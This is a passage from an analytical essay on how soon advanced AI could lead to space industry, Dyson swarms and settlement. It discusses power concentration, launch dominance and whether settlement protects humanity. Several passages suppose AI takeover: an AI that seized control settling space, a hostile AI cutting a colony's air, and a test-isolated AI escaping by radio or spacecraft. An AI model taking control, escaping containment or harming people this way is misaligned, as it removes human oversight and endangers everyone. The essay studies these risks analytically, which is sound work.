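These plans failed because governments stopped paying for them, not because they were physically impossible. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. The record therefore counts less against forecasts that assume advanced AI, which could make engineering and labour very cheap. But O'Neill's plan also needed customers for its solar power, and a lunar factory built with cheap labour might still lack customers.

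Forecasts of AI have held up better so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, so events are taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. That comparison covers less than two years and mostly concerns software. Still, it suggests that a correction for optimism should lengthen the timelines for the physical steps by a much larger factor than the timeline for advanced AI.

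The people who build such models have reasons to be optimistic about them. Few would spend months modelling a Dyson swarm they thought impossible, and overlooked obstacles nearly always add time. For example, an earlier model that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, worked on gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. In its August update, the project also acknowledged that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

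Sceptics can also be wrong. Kokotajlo says that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was about to stall, and that within a couple of years developers had overcome every barrier these sceptics named. His examples are about AI, though, and sceptics of space timetables have usually been right.

Even a modest, plausible correction to the research time changes the estimate a lot, so the forecast supports little more than a range of decades. SpaceX's lunar lander is on course to take seven years instead of three. If research in the middle case takes longer by the same factor, the first million tonnes of industry arrives 40 years after advanced AI instead of 25. The chance of reaching that milestone within 30 years then falls from 56% to 16%, because only the fast case still meets that deadline.

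### What would change the estimate

The most useful measurement would be how long robots take to double their own number. Sales figures do not show this, because people still build the robots. A better test would be to have robots do all the physical work in a robot factory and count the months until its output, after paying for the parts it bought, equaled the robots and machines inside it. If doubling took two years instead of one, the middle case would reach a million tonnes of industry 13 years later and the nearly complete swarm 60 years later. If it took three months, these milestones would come 10 and 45 years sooner.

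A factory on Earth could also test closure by working from imitation lunar rock and sunlight. Engineers would record what share of its own parts it could make and which it still had to import. An increase from 50% to 90% would be encouraging, but which parts it still imported would matter more than the percentage. A factory that imported only motors would be much closer to independence than one that imported only advanced chips, even if both made the same share of their own mass.

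Evidence on research speed should come from physical projects. If a company used AI to take a new rocket engine from first drawing to reliable flight in one year instead of eight, long research times would look much less likely. After that, it would be more useful to know how long machinery could run on the Moon without repairs.

Spending and politics would also be informative. If a company spent its own money on parts made on the Moon when it could have launched the same parts from Earth, that would be good evidence of demand. A treaty that limited new power stations and let inspectors count them would make both the slow case and the never case more likely.

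The AI Futures Project tests its scenarios by writing a detailed timeline and later measuring how far events lag behind it. Forecasters could do the same for space, starting with dates for the first motor built from lunar metal and the first factory to run unattended for a year. They would also need to look further ahead than Metaculus does. Its five-year question about a Dyson swarm cannot distinguish between the three cases, because even in the fast case the first seed factory would start working only six and a half years after advanced AI. Asking the same question for 10 and 30 years after advanced AI would separate them.

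## How a short gap could concentrate power

Nobody owns the Sun's energy or the metal in the asteroids, so a country or company with a lead in AI could take most of both without attacking anyone. Technological leads usually fade as rivals learn to build the same things, but a leader that used its few years ahead to build most of the solar system's industry would still have that industry after its rivals caught up. A shorter gap between advanced AI and space expansion makes it more likely that whoever led in AI would still be ahead when building that industry became possible.

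MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons. Those weapons are long obsolete, but Russia is still powerful largely because it kept the land. The comparison is imperfect because Russia took much of that land by force from people who lived there. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leader in space could come to dominate other countries without military action, and even without making them poorer than before. Other countries might therefore see no obvious moment to object.

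In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how much of the solar system's resources a leading country could take. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources in space, especially if other countries saw the expansion coming. If being first brought large extra advantages, it might get more than 90%. Davidson leaves open which would happen, but argues that even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States had 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. If everyone stayed on Earth, its technology would eventually stop improving and other countries would catch up. But if it took 90% of the solar system's resources before they caught up, they would have only a tenth of the energy and material even after copying all its technology.

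### Whether one country could outgrow the rest on Earth

A country might reach 90% of world output without going to space at all, if growth kept speeding up as economies got larger. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson instead uses an equation in which larger economies grow faster:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the country that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose the world had two separate economies, one with 60% of total output and the other with 40%. By the time total output had grown 60-fold, the larger economy would have 98% of it. If energy use grew by the same factor, waste heat would only be starting to give industry a reason to leave Earth, so one economy could produce nearly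 all the world's output before space mattered much.

But the equation also implies extremely fast growth. If the larger economy's first doubling took a year, its sixth would take 11 days. Davidson thinks technology might eventually allow doubling in weeks, but Binder estimates four to eight months for an economy that AI had redesigned around existing methods. If growth levelled off at one doubling a year for everyone, each country would keep whatever share it had reached by then.

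Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To pull away, a country or alliance therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

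The leader would also have to accept a temporary loss of output, since no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, American companies would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. That would be a disaster today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The loss would be smaller if trade ended gradually.

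Copying by other countries is a bigger obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the last century partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. After advanced AI arrives, American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German companies might use American AI to build robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

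An alliance that managed this might also worry that some of its members would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government that could stop part of it from breaking away.

In an online discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a critic who had worked on *AI 2027* argued that followers would copy the leader's technology too slowly to matter, because people reverse-engineer new products at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and every copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, even if it was worse. He accepted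 that six months could be a huge advantage at the height of an intelligence explosion, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. But he expected followers to get AI about as good as the leader's once the explosion slowed.

Their disagreement then depends on how fast factories can multiply. A leader whose factories doubled in less than three months might own more than half of the world's useful machinery before anyone caught up. If doubling took a year, as most estimates for early automated industry suggest, a six-month lead would allow less than one doubling.

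The same arithmetic makes it hard for a single company to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one that buys $1 trillion of factories and robots and then has nine months before rivals get equally good AI. Everyone else's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company's would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight years. Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world. He now thinks it more plausible than he did, because a company at the end of an intelligence explosion would have much better AI than he first assumed.

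### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone divides the competition into three stages. In the first, countries, companies or AI systems compete for control of Earth, through the most capable AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy by building Dyson swarms. If there is still no winner, they compete for other stars. As a rough guess, Stone gives the first stage about 70% of the influence over who controls the long-run future, the second about 30%, and the third almost none.

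Stone gives the third stage a low weight, even though nearly all the resources are at other stars, because whoever controls the Sun's energy could launch more and faster probes than anyone else and could interfere with other people's launches. Suppose one country sends a craft to the nearest star while its rival stays home and builds a swarm. Stone thinks that, without a swarm to power it, the craft would struggle to arrive in much less than a century. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take a little over eight years, so the rival could launch one 90 years later and still get there first.

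The second stage could begin without anyone planning to seize the Sun. In Stone's example, AI transforms the economy in 2030 and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. They start making solar panels from what they mine, because they need power for more mining. By then they are about five years ahead, and nobody can launch enough equipment from Earth to catch up.

Davidson objected that Earth has so much room for growth that one country might gain a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. If so, space would add little to the leader's power, although it could still make that power last. The two-economy calculation supports him if growth keeps accelerating, but not if it settles at a steady rate.

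Another critic doubted that anyone would get a long head start. Whoever could build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and everyone with that technology would start at once. The critic compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow for a century. This is a good argument against leads that come from hesitation, but it works less well against leads that come from better technology, because a country can't build machines it doesn't know how to make. Stone replies that a weaker country might put its effort into space while the strongest one was busy on Earth. That is possible, since a leader interested in quick returns might stay where manufacturing was cheaper.

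### What a head start would be worth

Stone estimates that after roughly 36 years, near the end of construction, the first builder of a swarm could have about five times as much energy as its rival. A fivefold advantage is about 2.3 doublings, which equals a head start of about a year and a half at the eight-month doubling time in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

A latecomer could try to catch up by spending more. Stone calculates that the first builder would have about 80 times its initial collector area after four years of growth, and about 150 times after five. If the leader had spent $500 million on its first collectors, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match the leader's collector area.

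These figures assume that both sides use the same technology, that collectors cost the same four years later, and that nobody attacks anyone. They also assume that the latecomer can catch up only by launching more equipment, but it might instead grow faster. The leader's collector area doubles about every seven and a half months. A latecomer that began with the same $500 million but doubled its area every four months would overtake the leader in about four and a half years. Since AI would still be improving the designs, starting later could be an advantage.

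The Sun's output is also limited. If the leader had five times its rival's energy when all the sunlight had been claimed, it would have five-sixths of the total. Stone doubts that they would settle into sharing the sunlight, because either could put new collectors closer to the Sun and shade the other's. The leader might also use its extra energy to destroy its rival's swarm.

Secrecy could lengthen a lead, since from Earth the first stages might look like ordinary asteroid mining. Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could hide these stages, and even then not for long. One of Stone's critics thought a research effort larger than Apollo would be necessary, and an effort that large would be very hard to keep secret.

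A head start, like cheating on an agreement, gives a larger advantage when industry doubles quickly. The table shows how many times larger the leader's industry would be if both sides grew at the same rate from the same starting size.

| Head start | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 times | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 years | 17 million times | 4 times | 1.3 times |
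| 5 years | Leader has nearly finished its swarm | 32 times | 2 times |

A lead of half a year could decide the outcome at one doubling a month, but even a long lead gives little advantage at one doubling every five years.

### Whether control of launch would mean control of space

The United States already has a large lead in the rockets that would carry the first factories. Its payloads made up 85% of the roughly 3,000 tons that reached orbit in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *SpaceX’s Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026). Most of that lead belongs to SpaceX, which handles roughly 87% of the world's launch mass, according to International Business Times' *5 Biggest Competitors Challenging SpaceX's Dominance of the Space Industry in 2026* (2026). The company also handles more than five in six American launches, according to *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the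 U.S. Space Launch Market”*, a summary by Georgetown University's CSET. A US government that wanted to use this lead would depend heavily on SpaceX.

Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, thinks SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once Starship is flying. He discussed the estimate with Davidson in Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Other countries launched about 450 tons of payload in 2025, so a 99% share would require the United States to launch about 45,000 tons a year. At 100 tons per Starship, that would take around 420 flights a year on top of today's American launches. This is far below Musk's target, but Starship has only just begun to reach orbit. If other countries quadrupled their launches in the meantime, the United States would need about 1,800 Starship flights a year.

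Controlling 99% of the world's launch capacity would not by itself stop others from expanding into space. Metzger's lunar plan needs up to 168 tonnes in low Earth orbit, and other countries together already launch more than that every year. A rival with a good enough seed factory could send it to the Moon using the remaining 1% of capacity, and the factory would then grow from local material.

A country with many more rockets could also try more designs in space, learn faster from failures and fill the most useful orbits first. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether it could "pull up the ladder" by stopping its rivals from reaching space at all.

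Space debris is the best-studied way a short gap might concentrate power. A collision in orbit produces fragments that can cause more collisions, and a runaway chain of these collisions is called Kessler syndrome. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Fin Moorhouse investigates whether someone could leave Earth first and then fill the orbits behind them with enough debris to stop everyone else. He concludes that accidental debris would not block launches even on worst-case assumptions. Deliberate debris could make the most useful orbits unusable, but it probably wouldn't stop rockets from passing through on their way to the Moon or beyond. Rockets would be exposed only briefly, and engineers could add shielding, though the added weight would be large but manageable. Other countries would also have a chance to notice and intervene.

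Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) is a rough research note, and he is less confident in its methods than usual. But he first suspected that debris could be very important for humanity's long-run future and came to think it was "much less of a big deal", as he wrote in *could space debris block access to outer space*, an online discussion of his work. He thinks there could be much better ways to block launches.

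Missile defence is the obvious candidate for controlling access to space. President Trump's proposed Golden Dome shield would include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning, according to CFR's *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison*, an interview with a defence analyst. Such interceptors might also be able to hit a rocket carrying a satellite. Their owner could then decide which launches to allow, at least until others found a way around them.

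Parrack and Davidson mention that rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. A country with many rockets could replace lost satellites, and Gupta and Reddie (2023) argue in *Proliferate, Don't Obliterate* that quick replacement makes anti-satellite weapons much less useful. This would favour the leader in launch for as long as its launch sites survived.

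### Nuclear deterrence and a US–China bargain

Shooting down another country's rockets would be an act of war, and the countries most worth keeping out of space have nuclear weapons. The United States could safely shoot down their rockets only if it could stop the retaliation. That would require a nearly perfect missile shield, since one that stopped 95% of 1,000 warheads would still let 50 through. During an industrial explosion, a rival could also build many more missiles, along with submarines or other ways to get around the shield.

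An imperfect shield could still be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in their Forethought paper that a country which expects its rival to complete an effective missile defence may feel pressure to strike before the defence is ready. Russia and China already say that Golden Dome is destabilising, according to CSIS's 2025 discussion *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability*. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out of space but hold back from using them. That seems the most likely outcome while retaliation is possible, but it is much less certain if leaders come to believe that their shield works or that a rival is about to overtake them.

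China might overtake the United States on Earth even if it stayed behind in space, because it has a large manufacturing base and a fast-growing robot industry. Parrack and Davidson consider whether an American lead in space could offset this, and how that lead could shape a grand bargain between the two countries. Both could have a reason to negotiate, since each would have something the other feared.

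The amount of energy available makes such a bargain more attractive. Suppose the United States and China each had an even chance of ending up with nearly all of the Sun's output or nearly none. An equal split would guarantee each country nearly ten trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. Most governments would surely prefer that to a coin toss, even ignoring the risk of nuclear war. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that leaders who understood how much wealth was coming might care less about getting a slightly larger share.

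Launch dominance would affect the terms of a bargain. If both sides thought the United States had a 90% chance of winning a race, it would probably demand much more than half. So Starship could influence a bargain even if no race ever took place. Leaders who wanted domination for its own sake might refuse any split, however much energy it gave them.

A bargain would also have to survive later changes in power. China would gain little from a promise of half the Sun's energy if the United States could safely break it 20 years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help, for example if both countries built automated militaries that verifiably could not violate the agreement. Nobody has built such a system, and each side would have to trust that the other had no second military outside the system.

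### What a longer gap would change

A long gap would give rivals time to catch up before anyone could take much in space. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Suppose one country began two years ahead in AI and its rivals halved the remaining lead every five years. The lead would be six months after ten years and about 11 days after 30 years. If space industry then doubled every year, the leader's would be four times as large as its rivals' with no gap, 1.4 times as large with a ten-year gap and about 2% larger with a 30-year gap. Even Davidson's critic agreed that the countries behind might catch up, or nearly catch up, if industrial growth took many years after the intelligence explosion ended.

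But a long gap could also give the leader time to dominate the world economy. If growth kept accelerating and the leader prevented others from copying it, it might have 98% of world output before the first lunar factory was running. Waiting would then make the distribution of space more unequal. So the risk of concentrated power depends on how large the lead is when off-Earth industry starts to grow, and a long gap reduces that risk only if the lead shrinks during it.

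A longer gap would also give countries more time to agree on who gets what. The extra time would help most if they negotiated early, when none of them could be sure of winning, because a country that was clearly ahead would have less reason to share.

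## Who would settle space, and whether settlement protects humanity from AI

The sooner space expansion follows advanced AI, the less likely people are to be the first settlers. Robots could work on the Moon as soon as somebody built them and sent them there. People would also need air, food, shielding and perhaps artificial gravity, and a lasting settlement would need children who could grow up and have healthy children of their own. Nobody knows whether people can reproduce and grow up healthy on the Moon or Mars.

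### What human settlers would need

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make the best-known case against hurrying in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. In an extract, *A bun in the (space) oven* (2025), they write that they know of no study that followed a mammal in space from conception through birth, let alone to the next generation. Some shorter experiments on newts, geckos, rats and other animals found more abnormalities and deaths among the young, while others went well or found early abnormalities that later disappeared. Nobody has spent more than about 1.3 years in space at a stretch, and nobody has been pregnant there.

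Weightless astronauts lose about 1% of their bone a month even though they exercise for hours every day, according to the Weinersmiths' *Book excerpt*. A baby can't do that exercise, and a mother with a weakened pelvis might not be able to give birth safely. Mars has about 38% of Earth's gravity, which might be enough to prevent these problems, but National Geographic reports that nobody is close to working out how partial gravity affects reproduction in mammals.

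Radiation is another problem because it damages sperm and eggs. Mars offers little protection, since its atmosphere is only about 1% as thick as Earth's and its magnetic field is weak, as Zach Weinersmith explained in an interview, *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space*.

Settlers would also have to recycle their air and water and grow their own food. Even small impurities matter in sealed air, and NASA's limit for carbon monoxide falls from 425 parts per million for an hour to 15 for stays of more than a thousand days. The best precedent for a whole ecosystem may be Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in the Arizona desert where eight people spent two years and ended up hungry and angry with one another, as Zach Weinersmith told Scientific American in *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*.

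The Weinersmiths think it would take decades of expensive research to make reproduction in space safe. If Martian children had three times the usual rate of abnormalities, doctors would struggle to tell whether gravity, radiation, the air or some combination was the cause. The Weinersmiths would therefore finish the research first, then send a large population within a few years so that the settlement had enough doctors and carers from the start.

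Dale Skran replied for the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement. Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, agrees that nobody should have children in weightlessness and wants experiments before anyone tries it on Mars. But he thinks the first settlers should live in rotating habitats, where they could have full Earth gravity. In a ring of radius *r* that turns once every *T* seconds, the artificial gravity is:

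acceleration = 4π²*r* ÷ *T*²

Skran cites a 1975 NASA design for a habitat with a radius of 830 metres that would house 10,000 people. It would have to turn about once a minute to match Earth's gravity. The structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes, or about 1,000 Starship loads, and the shielding would weigh far more. Earth's atmosphere puts about ten tonnes of air above each square metre of ground, and matching that shielding would take roughly six metres of lunar soil. Skran therefore wants to build the habitats from lunar material. He also likes the Weinersmiths' own idea of raising children in a habitat orbiting Mars and letting them move to the surface later.

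The two sides disagree mainly about when to start, and less about biology. Skran thinks a good orbiting laboratory for rodents could show within a decade how much gravity people need, and he doubts that waiting alone would produce the technology. The Weinersmiths' caution is well founded for Mars but weaker for rotating habitats, which they concede might solve almost all the medical problems. However, those habitats require an off-Earth industry that doesn't exist. Even Skran expects a self-sustaining civilisation in space to take hundreds of years.

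### Why machines would probably go first

Advanced AI could speed up much of this work, but it couldn't make children grow up faster. A laboratory could follow ten generations of mice in about two and a half years, but a single human generation takes at least 20. It would therefore take around 40 years from the first births to show that people born in Martian gravity can raise healthy children.

Factories would not have to wait for that. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, off-Earth industry reaches a million tonnes 25 years after advanced AI. By then, even a child born on Mars the day advanced AI arrived would only just be old enough to start a family. In the fast case, machines nearly complete a Dyson swarm within 12 years. If the gap were a century or more, people would have time to do the medical research and might go at the same time as the machines.

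Machines have an even larger advantage in interstellar travel, because Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would take far less energy to launch than a crewed ship of thousands of tonnes.

After the first machines left, what happened to people would depend on who controlled the machines. If people did, robots could build habitats and fill them with air and soil before anyone moved in. A million tonnes of industry that doubled every year could, in one year, build enough structure to house more than 60,000 people, not counting shielding. Ivliev recounts Albrecht's 1988 argument that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space. They might still choose the destination, but they would depend on the machines for air.

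Digital minds could also settle space, either as copies of human brains or as new minds with lives somewhat like ours. They would need electricity and spare parts instead of air and food. Nobody knows how to copy a brain or how much data a copy would take. If it took 10¹⁷ bits, one gram of DNA memory could hold 10,000 people, whereas a single human settler might need ten tonnes of equipment.

Whether such a copy would be conscious, or the same person, matters a great deal. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists the replacement of sentient beings by non-sentient AI among the ways a galactic civilisation could lose its value. Skran worries that people who could upload themselves into pleasant virtual worlds might never settle space.

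AI systems might also settle space for their own purposes, with human consent. Governments might let them have some star systems and reserve the rest for people. Such an agreement would mean little if governments signed it in a hurry or were too weak to refuse, and both are more likely if the gap between advanced AI and deep-space expansion is short.

An AI that had taken control could settle space without anyone's agreement. It could use the same factories and probes that people would, so the first launches might look the same whether people had ordered them, agreed to them or lost the power to stop them.

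### Mars as a second home

Elon Musk wants a self-sustaining city on Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation on Earth. Weinersmith and Weinersmith reported in 2023 that he expected people to land on Mars in 2029 and thought a city of a million could exist 20 or 30 years later.

Skran doubts that even Musk believes his own numbers, but defends the hurry because nobody knows how long civilisation will remain able to reach space. He argues that if that period is very short, humanity will die out whatever it does about settlement, and if it is very long, people can take their time. Hurrying makes a difference only if there is just enough time for people who hurry. Skran therefore thinks it gives the best chance of survival.

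That reasoning works only if hurrying doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and rushing to build advanced AI in order to reach Mars sooner might do that. Skran also says that settlement will improve humanity's chances only after centuries of work. If AI becomes dangerous within a few decades, settlement will come too late by his timetable.

Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours in *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that settling space won't help with threats to civilisation any time soon unless AI becomes extremely good. That exception is a problem for anyone who wants a refuge from AI, because an AI able to build the refuge in time might be the one they wanted to escape.

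### Garrett's argument, premise by premise

Garrett, the astronomer who thinks AI may destroy civilisations before they spread, makes the most explicit argument for settlement as protection from AI. His first premise is that superintelligence will arrive well before self-sustaining settlements, because AI is mostly a problem of computation, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment.

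Recent history supports this, since AI has progressed much faster than efforts to make Mars habitable. But if AI cut the wait for settlement from centuries to 30 years, a civilisation would be exposed for a much shorter time.

The second premise is that AI can destroy everyone on a single planet, through a nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence. A superintelligence would not need its makers and might regard them as a nuisance that used up energy and space. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because he can't see what the AI would gain from a slow, fragile biological partner.

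These are ways a disaster could happen, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. That is a serious gap in his explanation for why astronomers have found no other civilisations, because that explanation requires almost every civilisation to fail. The gap matters less for decisions on Earth, where even a 5% chance of disaster would be a good reason for precautions.

Garrett thinks good regulation would be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", because countries have different priorities, some would cheat, and AI would change faster than the rules. Yet he concludes that survival may depend on both strict regulation and faster progress towards living on several planets. If regulation is as hard as he thinks, settlement has to provide most of the protection.

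The last premise is that settling space could protect humanity from AI. Garrett argues that if AI destroyed one planet, people on others might survive and learn from the failure. Isolated outposts could also be used to test new AI without endangering everyone. But a test site would be safe only if the AI couldn't escape by radio or spacecraft, and an AI clever enough to need isolating might find a way. Garrett's argument is therefore stronger for nuclear war than for superintelligence.

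### Which dangers distance helps with

Distance protects people from dangers that cannot travel. The table assumes that a settlement on Mars could already support itself.

| Danger on Earth | Would the settlement help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact or huge volcanic eruption | Yes | It affects only one planet |
| Pandemic | Usually | Most infections would show themselves during a journey of several months |
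| Nuclear war | Usually | Attackers would have to send missiles to every settlement |
| Hostile AI without spacecraft | For a time | It might send copies of itself by radio or build spacecraft later |
| Hostile AI with its own space industry | Very little | It could go anywhere that people could |

Even in the first three cases, Mars may not be the best refuge. Stone points out that almost none of these disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars already is. People in a deep shelter on Earth would have normal gravity and could eventually go outside.

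Adding more settlements helps only against dangers that strike them separately. Suppose that each of *n* settlements, counting Earth, has a chance *p* of dying out in a given century for local reasons, and that there is a chance *c* of something that kills everyone everywhere. Then:

chance of extinction = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 10% and *c* is 1%, the chance of extinction is 10.9% with only Earth, 2% with one other settlement and 1.1% with two. After that, more settlements hardly help, because the chance can't fall below 1%.

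Hostile AI probably belongs mostly in *c*. If the gap were short, settlers would probably rely on AI from the same few companies that supplied everyone on Earth. They would also rely on it more heavily than people on Earth would. If the AI turned against people, it could switch off a Martian city's air supply, a danger that villagers on Earth wouldn't face.

### Whether settlement would end the period of high risk

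Many people who want to protect the far future believe humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk of extinction is high but will soon fall. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, and he doesn't think space settlement would reduce the risk enough.

The dispute matters because a constant high risk makes any single act of protection much less valuable. If the risk of extinction were 20% every century, humanity could expect to complete about four centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone would raise that to 4.5. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% after this century, humanity could expect to complete about 800 centuries, and the same effort would add another 100. So the effort would be worth 200 times as much if the time of perils ended soon.

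Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that settlement might be enough to secure a long future, because that requires only a few survivors. Long distances would make war between planets difficult and often pointless, much as Bolivia and Bhutan have little to fight about. Ideas and hostile AI could still travel as signals at the speed of light, and Rendall quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks an AI that destroyed one planet would probably destroy them all. But someone has to receive the signals, and some settlers might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and deliberately cut off contact. A superintelligence of their own might help them keep messages out.

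In the discussion of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critic objected that a hostile AI could send a probe instead of a message, and that a probe would be easier to build and launch than a human colony. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so nowhere in the solar system is very far away. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down a few hermits, and that the hermits would have time to see the attack coming. The critic answered that an AI might be interested in taking the hermits' resources rather than killing them, and that an AI that meant to use all the matter in the solar system would eventually reach them.

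Another commenter pointed out that a settlement might need technology at least as advanced as ours to stay alive. That undermines Rendall's suggestion that some settlers could survive by giving up modern technology, which people can do on Earth but not on Mars. A third commenter, however, argued that a settlement could make extinction less likely without being fully independent, as long as it could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth.

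Rendall makes a good case that settlement could lower the risk from disease and war. His case is much weaker for AI, because the best defence for settlers who live as hermits is a superintelligence they can trust. If people knew how to build one, they could use it to protect Earth too. Rendall also accepts that survival isn't all that matters, since most settlements could be terrible places to live.

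### Dangers to a whole galaxy

Stone thinks spreading to other stars could make extinction more likely. Some dangers might destroy a civilisation of any size, and each new settlement would be another place where such a danger could start. One example is a self-replicating probe that hunts down every civilisation it finds. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space falls into a more stable state. The resulting bubble would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached.

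If *N* star systems each have a chance *p* per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so within *t* centuries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

If each of 100 million settled systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, the risk to the whole galaxy is about 10% a century and more than 99.99% over 10,000 years. Stone concludes that disaster is effectively certain in the long run, and thinks the most likely culprit would be somebody who wanted to end enormous suffering.

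The conclusion follows only if the risk stays roughly constant. If the risk to the galaxy began at 10% a century and halved every century afterwards, the chance that anything ever went wrong would be about 19%. If better safeguards made each system a million times less dangerous but the risk then stayed constant, disaster would become nearly certain only after about ten billion years, instead of 10,000.

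Stone also has to show that the dangers are real. For ten of them, the essay gives rough odds that each is possible and that it would destroy a galactic civilisation. If those odds were independent, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one danger was both real and fatal. Without self-replicating machines, superintelligence and hostile aliens, the figure would be 74%. Much of that 74% comes from vacuum decay, which Stone thinks has a 50% chance of being possible. But physics could permit vacuum decay without giving anyone a practical way to start it.

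The threat from machines, superintelligence and aliens depends largely on whether attackers would have the advantage. Stone thinks they would, arguing that weapons have always been more powerful than defences. Rendall, responding to an earlier version of this argument, said that most scholars of war who study the question think defenders usually have the advantage, and that distance should help defenders further.

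Distance might help defend against lasers, for example, by giving the target time to move. An attacker aims using light that has already travelled from the target, and the beam then has to travel back, so a spacecraft one light-second away has two seconds to move. If it accelerates at Earth's gravity, it can shift by 20 metres in that time. From one light-minute away, it can shift by about 70 kilometres. A planet can't dodge like this, but a Dyson swarm would have no single target whose loss would destroy everything.

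One critic of Stone's essay replied that interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that very capable AI would probably come first and have plenty of time to find solutions. The critic suggested that AI guards could then travel with the settlers and stop them from building anything too dangerous. Stone had suggested something similar in the discussion of Rendall's essay, but warned that constant surveillance might turn into tyranny.

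The critic is probably right about the order, since an interstellar launch is the milestone least likely to come before advanced AI. It is much less certain that there would be plenty of time. If the gap were short, probes might leave within a few years of the first off-Earth factory, and Stone notes that they could leave before anyone had built a superintelligence that shared human aims.

Another reply, in an online discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, was that no disaster could reach everyone once probes were flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light. A second commenter pointed out the mistake. Speeds close to that of light don't add up in the ordinary way. For two probes that leave in opposite directions at speed *v*, the speed of one as measured from the other is:

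2*v* ÷ (1 + *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. If two probes travel in opposite directions at 70% of light speed, their relative speed is about 94% of light speed, not 140%, so light from one can still reach the other.

Vacuum decay could therefore catch the probes too. Ignoring cosmic expansion, decay that began at Earth *T* years after the launch of a probe travelling at speed *v* would reach the probe after another *T* × *v* ÷ (*c* − *v*) years. At 99% of light speed, a probe with a 1,000-year head start would be caught 99,000 years after the decay began.

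The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements permanently out of one another's reach. The second commenter said this would take about 20 billion years, a figure from OpenAI's model o3 that another participant thought seemed accurate. A hostile probe that flew no faster than the settlers could not catch them while they kept moving, but it could reach them after they stopped to build.

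## How early settlement could fix the long-run future

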